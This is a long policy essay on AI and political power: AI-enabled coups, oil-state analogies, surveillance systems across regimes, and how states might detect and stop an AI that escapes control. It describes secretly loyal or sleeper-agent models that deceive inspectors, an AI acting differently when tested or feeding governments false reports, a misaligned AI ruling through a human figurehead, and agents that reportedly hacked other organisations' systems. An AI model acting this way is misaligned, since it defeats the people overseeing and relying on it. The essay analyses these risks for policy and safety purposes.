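Sir Richard Dearlove made a related argument when he asked Hinton about autocracy on the One Decision podcast. Hinton had said that AI would put many people out of work and that societies would need something like a universal basic income. Dearlove replied that a society in which the government gives everyone money would have to be controlled from the centre, so AI seemed to lead towards autocracy. Hinton tentatively agreed, but his reason was the control that oligarchs such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have over AI.

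Kulveit and colleagues extend Dearlove's point. Citizens have some leverage over a government they fund, but if the government instead pays them out of wealth that AI produces, it gains leverage over them. A basic income could therefore solve the economic problem and make the political one worse.

This account has difficulty explaining the treatment of pensioners. They do little paid work, don't serve in the army and cost the state a great deal, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners still live among people whose labour it does need, and that soldiers might be reluctant to enforce the cancellation of an election when their own parents would lose their vote. No state has yet been able to dispense with nearly all of its people, so the closest available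 test of the account is a state that doesn't need most people's taxes.

### Oil states and the supporters a ruler needs

In political science, a rentier state is one funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Its government can tax citizens very little, which gives them less reason to demand a say in government, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to behave similarly.

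The evidence on oil is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and did not find that growing oil income made a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping much more of the money.

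If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the income. A government that owned the leading AI systems, or took most of their profits, would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. If private companies kept the profits, the government would be poorer and the companies might become the greater political danger, as Hinton's remark about oligarchs suggests.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which is some reason to hope that established institutions can survive a new source of income. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs their work, and even the richest Gulf monarchies employ millions of workers, many of them foreign. Oil replaces some of a state's tax revenue, whereas advanced AI could replace the revenue, the workers and the soldiers together, so AI may affect governments more than oil has.

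Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill for use of their models. Governments would collect it on AI services bought for final use, in the country where the buyer uses them. This could replace lost revenue, even in countries with no AI companies. It would do less to restore citizens' leverage, because the state's revenue would still come from AI. The government would need people to have money to spend on AI services, but it might be giving them that money itself.

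*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, offers a more general theory of whom rulers serve. Every ruler depends on a winning coalition, the group of supporters whose backing is enough to keep the ruler in power. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on keeping supporters loyal. That is $1 million each for a coalition of 100 generals and officials but only $10 each for a coalition of 10 million voters, so a ruler who depends on voters does better to spend the money on roads or schools that all of them can use. If AI did the work of most of the generals and officials, the ruler would have even fewer people to satisfy.

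The theory's logic is persuasive, but its statistical support is weaker. The book measures coalition size using features of government that also distinguish democracies from autocracies, so it is hard to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reported in 2008 that most of the main results did not survive when they controlled for democracy properly. The theory also gives no direct reason for AI to shrink an elected leader's coalition, because the leader still needs people's votes. AI reduces the number of people a leader needs to rule by force, which helps an elected leader only if they are willing to ignore or rig an election.

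### Coups without soldiers

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. 190 legislators got inside and voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The constitution gave the legislators the right to hold that vote, but they were able to hold it partly because soldiers hesitated.

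*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to use it.

The simplest way to change the form of government with AI is to build loyalty to one person into the systems that replace soldiers and civil servants. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson told Gultasli why this would attract leaders. Officials can refuse illegal orders and delay doubtful ones, but a gun fires at whomever its owner chooses, and leaders may expect AI to be equally obedient. Such loyal systems would also help dictators. Palace insiders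 removed two-thirds of the autocrats in Svolik's data, and a ruler guarded by machines would have less to fear from those insiders.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company might instruct its systems to make the next generation covertly loyal to him, and that generation would do the same to its successors, until the army was using loyal systems. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. The army might test its systems carefully and still miss the hidden loyalty, particularly if the company's AI was far better than the inspectors' own.

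Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan a coup or hack into the army's robots. They might not need many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that outsiders might not notice, because AI companies have the most advanced systems before anyone else and may prefer to keep using them for their own research. Legislators and journalists could then be judging the danger from weaker public models.

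Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. The historical part of the argument, that coups depend on what other armed people do, has good support. The rest depends on how capable AI becomes and on how much force governments hand over to it.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with plans to unite the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, which would begin operating by 1 October 2027. A command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation. Congress may still slow the plan, since its support looks doubtful according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

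A drone command can still include people who could refuse an order. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, insists on "appropriate human judgment at every level" in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, and puts the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones. If every drone needed its own operator, 500,000 people could refuse an order, but only 500 could if each officer directed a thousand drones. The risk of a coup therefore depends more on how many people must approve each use of force than on the number of machines.

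An AI supplier can also refuse some government uses of its models, but this gives little protection when other suppliers can do the same work. Dean Ball, who worked for the Trump administration, told Persuasion that one Pentagon AI contract restricted mass domestic surveillance and weapons that select and kill people without human intervention. The department expanded the contract in July 2025 with basically the same limits, and Michael began reviewing such contracts that autumn. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security threat and stopped using its models. Michael said this was not hard, and the department still uses models from Google, OpenAI and Musk's company.

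### Six AI systems in democracies and autocracies

Governments with very different constitutions already use AI for surveillance and policing. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six such systems to find out which features help a government act in authoritarian ways. They chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information that had credible evidence of machine learning or similar methods and enough public information in English. They also wanted a range of regimes, which they classified using V-Dem and ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights.

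| System | Country and V-Dem class in the study | Use | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Reading vehicle number plates | Still expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Looking for suspects in public places | Still expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | City abandoned it after bias audits |
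| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, closed autocracy | Flagging people in Xinjiang as security threats | Still expanding |
| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Recognising faces on the Moscow metro | Still expanding |

Sania and colleagues traced each system through ten stages, from first idea to current use, expecting clear differences between regimes. Instead, they found similar features in different combinations. Several systems combined databases that officials had created for other purposes. Moscow introduced Sfera as a modern way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Laws left gaps, and people ignored existing safeguards. Police officers must give a reason when they search Flock's records, but some give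 reasons too vague to check. Israel's army says that analysts verify Lavender's targets, but investigative reporters found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each.

These features did not follow regime type because many came from choices by developers, administrators and users, which can weaken oversight under any constitution. In a centralised system, the executive can exempt itself from the rules, as Russia did when it excluded the police and intelligence services from the limits in its 2022 law on biometric data. Nobody is clearly responsible when the system is decentralised. For example, businesses and residents' associations own the data their Flock cameras collect, and informal sharing with the police has let federal agents get round state laws.

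The study can't show that regime type makes no difference. It covers only six systems, and Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving those that restrain them for later work. They also compared features rather than the harm done, which ranges from biased results in a welfare trial to mass detention in Xinjiang. Democracies may be better at correcting a bad system. In the study, Amsterdam is the only government known to have formally scrapped one, and outside experts evaluated only the Dutch and British systems. But democracies also have these tools, and a leader who wanted to end democracy would inherit them.

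### Democracy with an obedient superintelligence

Some AI safety writers argue that superintelligence would end liberal democracy even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. Suppose a government agency builds the first one and the agency's director refuses to give it up. The president could order the army to seize the data centres, but the superintelligence could defeat the army. Congress could pass a law, but the director could ignore it. Elections and courts would continue only as long as the director allowed. This argument extends Hinton's capability claim to a person who commands the AI, and like his claim, it applies under any constitution.

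One reply is that the builder may not want power, or that the government may step in before the project is finished. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and did not use it to take over the United States. But the director in this example might need nobody's help, whereas Oppenheimer would have needed aircrews and military commanders to use the bomb. Another reply is that several superintelligences could keep one another in check, but this would work only if none got far ahead and they didn't combine against people.

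Developers could also train an AI to refuse orders that would destroy democracy, but people might then be unable to correct it. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant suggested building models that resist attempts to misuse them. Another objected that people could not reverse the decision if the AI's values turned out to be terrible.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful in *Liberalism Forever*. They define liberalism as market economies under democratic government, and argue that writers on gradual disempowerment and similar dangers underestimate how its institutions have steered societies past crises predicted earlier. They also examine the usual arguments for markets and democracy one by one. According to Forethought's introduction to an interview with them, also titled *Liberalism Forever*, they conclude that most of these arguments still hold with transformative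 AI and that several become stronger.

Their historical point is a fair warning against assuming that democracy is certain to end. But in every earlier crisis the state still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, so those crises don't show what happens when it stops needing them. A good argument for democracy also has to persuade whoever could abolish it. Davidson told Gultasli that AI could strengthen democracy by helping governments learn what people want and helping citizens judge whether policies serve them. This would make it easier for a willing government to respond to the public, but would not force any government to do so.

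### Whether one human ruler makes an AI takeover easier

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself. But a human takeover could make an AI takeover easier. A coup leader who had replaced soldiers, officials and engineers with AI would have removed most of the people able to notice or resist a disloyal system. In the model of veto holders, the AI would have only one person left to win over, and if it already ran the army and the ministries, it might not need even that person's consent.

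The danger could be greatest during the coup. A participant in the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that a plotter has to trust the AI with the means of seizing power, and can't easily use people to supervise it because most people would oppose the plot. Secret loyalties add to the problem, because a plotter who trains an AI to deceive inspectors without being detected also gives it a way to hide aims of its own.

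However, a single controller may guard the AI more closely than several competitors would. Companies that race one another have reason to cut short their safety tests, and a ruler who controlled all of them could end the race inside the country. Having fewer laboratories would also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. In the earlier example, five independent laboratories each had a 10% chance of losing control, so the chance that at least one would was 41%. A single laboratory would be safer than the five unless its own chance rose above 41%.

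Concentrating power might raise the risk that far. The ruler might have dismissed the engineers who used to report faults, and might depend on one trusted adviser as much as Tiberius did. Rivalry with other countries would also continue unless the ruler's lead was very large. Nobody has measured how much any of this would increase the risk, so the comparison could go either way.

The participant who described the plotter's problem thought that if the AI handed power to the coup leader, this would be good evidence that it was obedient. Another replied that a misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place for as long as he was useful. Suppose there was a 30% chance before the coup that the AI was misaligned, and that an obedient AI would always hand over power. If a misaligned AI would do so only 10% of the time, the handover reduces the chance of misalignment to about 4%. If it would do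 so 90% of the time, the chance is still 28%. The leader would learn very little from the handover if the AI expected to gain by waiting, and might rule for years as a figurehead without knowing it.

This uncertainty also weakens an argument that a coup could be the lesser evil. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's summary argues that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A reader replied that, on those figures, a coup that prevented an AI takeover would be an improvement if the chance of one was above 10%. But the coup might itself let an AI take power. If the chance of an AI takeover without a coup were 20%, the coup would reduce the expected harm only if its chance of ending in an AI takeover was below about 11%. Davidson has also argued that one person ruling the world might be worse than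 an AI takeover, in which case the calculation's premise is false.

Inspecting models for secret loyalties would reduce the risks of both misaligned AI and a coup, so a government that cares little about misalignment may still insist on inspections for fear of a coup. Other precautions may reduce one risk but increase the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres spread across democratic countries and many parties to keep access to the best AI. This would make it harder for one person to seize power, but could leave more laboratories that might lose control of a dangerous system. Merging the laboratories into one national project would reduce their number, but would give its director the exclusive access that makes a coup possible.

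## Whether a capable state can detect and stop a loss of control

Inspectors can find a disloyal model only if their government knows the model exists and employs people able to examine it, both of which depend on state capacity. Good planning would do little to stop a superintelligence, but it might help a great deal against a less capable system that had just escaped from a test.

To stop an AI system that has escaped human control, a government has to know which advanced AI systems exist, notice that one has gone wrong, have the legal power to intervene, act before the system is too well established to remove, and keep hospitals and banks running after it is shut off. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, provided it succeeded at the ones before. Its chance of succeeding at all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If its chance of noticing the failure is only 30%, the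 total falls to about 20%, and perfecting the other four steps would raise it only to 30%.

The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom had quite different strengths at the end of 2026.

| Step | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which systems exist | Voluntary federal access; some state disclosure laws | Registration of many public AI services | Compulsory notice of the largest models | Voluntary access |
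| Noticing a failure | State reporting deadlines, up to 15 days in California | Cyber incident reports within hours | Reports within 2 to 15 days | No general duty to report AI incidents |
| Legal power to act | Export controls and other general laws | Broad powers over companies | Power to restrict or recall models sold in the EU | General emergency law |
| Acting in time | Forced two models offline within about a day in June 2026 | National emergency plan lists AI security | May hold talks with a company before ordering changes | Ministers can make emergency rules before Parliament votes |
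| Running services without the AI | Contingency rules for banks and hospitals | Emergency plans for critical infrastructure | Continuity rules for banks and essential services | Continuity rules for banks |

### Knowing which systems exist

The EU has the clearest rule. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. In the United States, President Joe Biden ordered companies in October 2023 to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. An executive order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary government access to models, according to the *Miami Herald*. State law fills part of the gap. California and New York require developers to publish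 test results and a safety framework, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains.

Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before they offer it to the public. The authorities have registered hundreds of services, but the rule exempts systems that companies do not offer to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests leading models under agreements with their developers but has no statutory power to demand a model.

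Governments probably learn more from these arrangements about products on sale than about the models companies use internally. To address this, Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, proposes in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that assessors regularly examine the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. Her reason is that a test just before release comes under commercial pressure to finish quickly.

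A one-party state has some advantage in detecting and stopping a loss of control. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and the party has its own committees inside large firms, so officials can ask to see a model without waiting for a new statute. In a democracy, an election can undo a reporting rule, as the 2024 election undid Biden's. But officials under either system need enough expertise to understand the models they inspect, and neither system guarantees that they will have it.

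### Noticing a failure

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after. An AI that wanted to establish itself elsewhere would have had about a week before its developer noticed.

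Governments have mostly tried to get incidents reported faster. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis. The EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself off the company's servers. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a significant cyber incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour.

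These reporting deadlines matter only after a company has realised that something is wrong. Even China's one-hour limit would not have led to a report of the Hugging Face intrusion before 19 July.

SB 53 did not cover the intrusion, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI has since asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Unlike a reporting deadline, this requirement would address detection.

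In July 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues). The report found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies on tests and monitoring by developers, with little outside checking. Anyone can download and modify an open-source model, so nobody can monitor every copy. The report recommends that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, track computing resources, and protect employees who report problems.

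Detecting and stopping a loss of control is mostly technical work that any competent government could support. Politics matters more once an engineer has seen something alarming, because the engineer's willingness to report it depends on what happens to people who bring bad news.

### Legal power to act

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a commercial AI model without a new law. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) traces the shutdown to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who reportedly told senior officials on a Thursday that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, and obtained restricted information about cyberattacks. By Friday evening the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees,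 access to Fable 5 or the underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person familiar with the company, and switched both models off for everyone. Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The officials were worried about people misusing the model, and Anthropic obeyed them. An AI that resisted would have been a harder test. Export controls are also an awkward tool for stopping a loss of control because they restrict what foreigners can use. They would give the government much less power over a dangerous model used only by American employees inside an American company. Axios quotes Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, calling the process "very ad hoc". Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, who happened to be involved because large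 banks planned to use Mythos.

The other three governments would start from different laws. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but it can't switch off a data centre in Texas. A 2004 emergency law lets British ministers make temporary regulations, which lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. China's government faces fewer legal obstacles to ordering a company to stop. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre issued in September 2025, discusses loss of control and recommends that people keep the ability to interrupt AI systems, but it isn't binding.

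Amodei wants Congress to create standing powers of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government testers or approved outsiders would examine the models, and the authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait. The authorities could also halt work on a model that reached a given level of capability without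 meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had rejected the case for such a law in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace of the field, can slow down whenever they like, and already face huge product liability claims if their models cause harm. After the November essay, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would use regulation against smaller rivals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance but companies making small custom models can't.

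Sacks is right that the companies could do more without permission. Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January, and is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next. But neither company can make a competitor do the same. Liability also makes a company pay only after the damage is done, which helps little if the damage includes losing the courts. His point about fixed costs is weaker against a law limited to companies near the frontier, but such a law could miss the smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those models too.

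Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's principles but doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain a company that wanted to game them.

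A regulator also needs enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require that CAISI, the federal agency that tests AI, evaluate every frontier model before its release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. With too few testers, it might not finish evaluating a model before the developer was free to release it. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that 24 American experts expressed only limited optimism even before these proposals, when they were consulted on 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025.

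Legal power is the step where an autocracy has the clearest advantage, because its rulers can usually act first and find a legal basis afterwards. The United States acts more lawfully but more slowly, though the June shutdown suggests that both differences are smaller than a comparison of constitutions would imply.

### Acting in time

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress has since been slow to act. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September appeal, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. Six AI companies had signed an accord with Trump at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it was voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

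Emergency orders are much quicker than legislation, but officials must decide when the evidence justifies one. Shutting down an AI is worthwhile on average if the probability that it is out of control, multiplied by the loss a shutdown would prevent in that case, exceeds the cost of the shutdown. If the loss would be 100 times the cost, a government should act whenever the probability exceeds 1%. At that threshold, 99 in 100 shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary.

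An elected government that had shut down hospitals' AI systems in response to several false alarms might not dare to do it again. A dictator can ignore more complaints, but the provincial official who first raised a false alarm might lose his job, which would make his colleagues less willing to report problems. An agreed threshold for acting would help in both cases, because officials could cite it to justify their decisions. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

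China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This gives officials a reason to plan for such incidents, but the listing alone doesn't specify which data centre a duty officer should disconnect.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises can expose disagreements about who should act, but they reveal less about whether a state would detect a crisis, because the participants already know there is one.

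Delay also limits what a government can do. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and malware scanners may not be enough. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In 2025, Michael Vermeer, another RAND researcher, examined some extreme options for stopping an AI that had already spread worldwide, including shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. He found none of them dependable, and each could do immense harm.

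Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is useful mainly because it would give people time to examine a model before that model helps to build something harder to examine.

### Running services without the AI

Nolan quotes a member of Parliament who said British hospitals were using Fable 5 when Anthropic switched it off. The shutdown might have been far more disruptive if doctors had depended on the model for every prescription. A government that can't keep patients safe without an AI may be unable to disconnect it, even if it has the legal power to do so.

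In May 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's health service with ransomware, and managers shut down all its IT systems to contain the damage. Hospitals cancelled appointments and staff went back to pen and paper. The service took about four months to fully restore its servers. Staff still knew how to do their jobs by hand, but they might not after a decade of automation.

Laws already require many banks and hospitals to plan for the failure of their technology. These plans often assume that an organisation can restore its system or switch suppliers, but neither would help if officials no longer trusted any of the leading models. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) favours limiting an AI's uses, tools and permissions in advance. For example, a hospital might let an AI suggest a dose but leave a nurse in control of the pump. Gruetzemacher likewise argues for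 investing early in resilience, so that an AI nobody could bring back under control would have fewer systems to attack.

A state's ability to detect and stop a loss of control depends little on how it chooses its rulers. It depends more on money, training and how far automation has gone. For example, a poor state whose clinics still use paper records might manage better without AI than Denmark would.

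### Hinton's comparison of Washington and Beijing

Hinton considers some governments readier than others. The Chinese translation of his *Firing Line* interview carries the headline that China understands AI much more deeply than the US government does. He had explained the difference to the *Financial Times* in September 2025, saying that many Chinese politicians are engineers, who understand the danger in a way that lawyers and salesmen don't. He has much less confidence that the Trump administration will regulate AI.

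A leader who understands the danger is more likely to pay for inspectors and rehearse a shutdown. But Hinton praises only the leaders' understanding, and the Chinese state could still fail to notice that a model had escaped. Chan also describes officials in Beijing as more worried about unrest than about rogue AI, which suggests that some of China's controls may be aimed at a different threat. Officials who stop chatbots from discussing forbidden subjects aren't necessarily checking whether a model is hiding its aims.

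Hinton has called for a US approval body for AI like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before a company tests a new drug on people, it must submit its plans to the FDA, which can stop the trial. The company must then show that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. A similar rule for AI would make developers prove that a model was safe, whereas in June 2026 the government had to find a reason to stop one. The power to stop early trials is particularly relevant because an AI could escape while its developer was still using it internally.

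The comparison with FDA drug approval has limits, which also apply to Amodei's proposals. Unlike a pill, an AI might behave differently because it is being tested. The FDA aims to complete a standard drug review in about ten months, by which time an AI company may have trained several more models. The agency's leaders also answer to the president, so if Hinton is right to doubt the administration's judgement about AI, he has some reason to doubt an approval body that it would staff.

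This is consistent with his view that AI threatens every government. Suppose two countries each have a 10% chance that a dangerous but beatable AI escapes, and their chances of stopping it are 59% and 20%, as in the earlier example. The chance that an AI escapes and nobody stops it is then about 4% in the first country and 8% in the second. Both might be equally helpless against a superintelligence.

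### Preparedness and COVID-19

Nobody can yet compare how countries respond to an AI takeover, but researchers have compared how they coped with COVID-19. The largest such study, published in *The Lancet* in 2022 by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The study estimated how many people in each country caught the virus, including unrecorded cases, and what proportion of them died. It adjusted these figures for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as the age of the population, and then looked for links between the adjusted figures and measures of preparedness, health care, politics and trust.

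A study of the Covid-19 pandemic found that countries with high scores on the standard indices of pandemic preparedness did not have meaningfully lower rates of infection or of death among those infected. The United States had ranked first on one of these indices in 2019. It also found no clear link between these rates and democracy or the study's measures of state capacity. Infection rates were much more closely linked to trust. They were lower where people trusted their government and each other, and where there was less corruption. If these links were causal, raising trust in government in every country to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40%.

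The links may not be causal, since places where people trust each other also differ in many other ways. The results also depend on the outcome measured. A 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age and undercounting. The *Lancet* study is therefore a reason not to rely on preparedness scores, but only weak evidence that preparation is useless.

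Trust would also matter less in an AI emergency than in a pandemic. Millions of people had to change their behaviour to slow COVID-19, whereas a few engineers and officials might be enough to disconnect an AI. Unlike a virus, an AI could read the government's plans and send it false reports. Governments could correct their mistakes over several waves of COVID-19, but they might not get a second chance with an AI.

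Trust in the government would matter more in a long shutdown. People would have to accept weeks of cancelled operations and delayed payments because the government told them that a useful system was dangerous, possibly while that system told them the opposite. A democracy in which half the population disbelieves the government could find this harder than a trusted autocracy. The study is also a reason for caution about the comparison of laws and plans above, because a government can fail to carry out an impressive plan.

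### When a strong state is a liability

A capable state may be better at stopping an AI and also more useful to an AI that defeats it. In July 2009, after deadly riots in Xinjiang, the Chinese government cut off most of the region's internet access and kept the restrictions in place for about ten months. A government could use such controls to isolate a rogue AI, but an AI that gained them could cut off everyone trying to stop it. The danger grows if one system also holds the population's records, payments and location data, and if the state has automated its armed forces.

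A competent state need not centralise its systems. Estonia, a democracy, provides nearly all its public services online, but its agencies keep separate databases and exchange information through a secure network. An intruder who captured one database would not automatically have the rest. A poorer state may have less for an AI to seize because it has automated less, but it would also have fewer people able to notice the intruder. State capacity therefore reduces the chance of a takeover most reliably when the government keeps its tools separate and under human control.

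The COVID-19 pandemic also showed how political secrecy can keep a capable state from responding in time. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system through which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to the national authorities. When doctors in Wuhan began seeing an unusual pneumonia in December 2019, local officials reportedly kept cases out of the system. On 3 January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. The government confirmed only on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. The United States had a free press but still lost much of February because its first official test kits were faulty, which was mostly a failure of competence rather than politics.

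In a democracy, the first people to notice a failing AI may work for a company that has reasons to keep quiet. Uber hid the theft of data about 57 million customers and drivers for roughly a year before disclosing it in November 2017. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation, which may deter others but came too late to warn anyone. California's AI law protects some employees who speak up, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it does not protect outside firms that evaluate models. The public can't get companies' incident reports through records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), state legislators and the governor can see them, but sometimes only after details that companies call trade secrets are removed.

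Journalists, courts and rival companies give a democracy more ways to discover what a firm has hidden, so its government should on average learn of a problem sooner. The advantage may be small when the only evidence is on the firm's servers. China's leading AI developers are also mostly private companies. Their managers may withhold a warning to protect the business, and officials who do receive it may not pass it on because they fear for their careers.

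## How one country's failure becomes every country's problem

A country that notices its own AI failures early may still suffer from a failure that another country missed or hid. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Australian voters and regulators had no say in how an American company ran those agents. If a much more capable system escaped, it could copy itself to servers in dozens of countries whose courts and newspapers had no chance to prevent the escape.

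### Protection set by the weakest contributor

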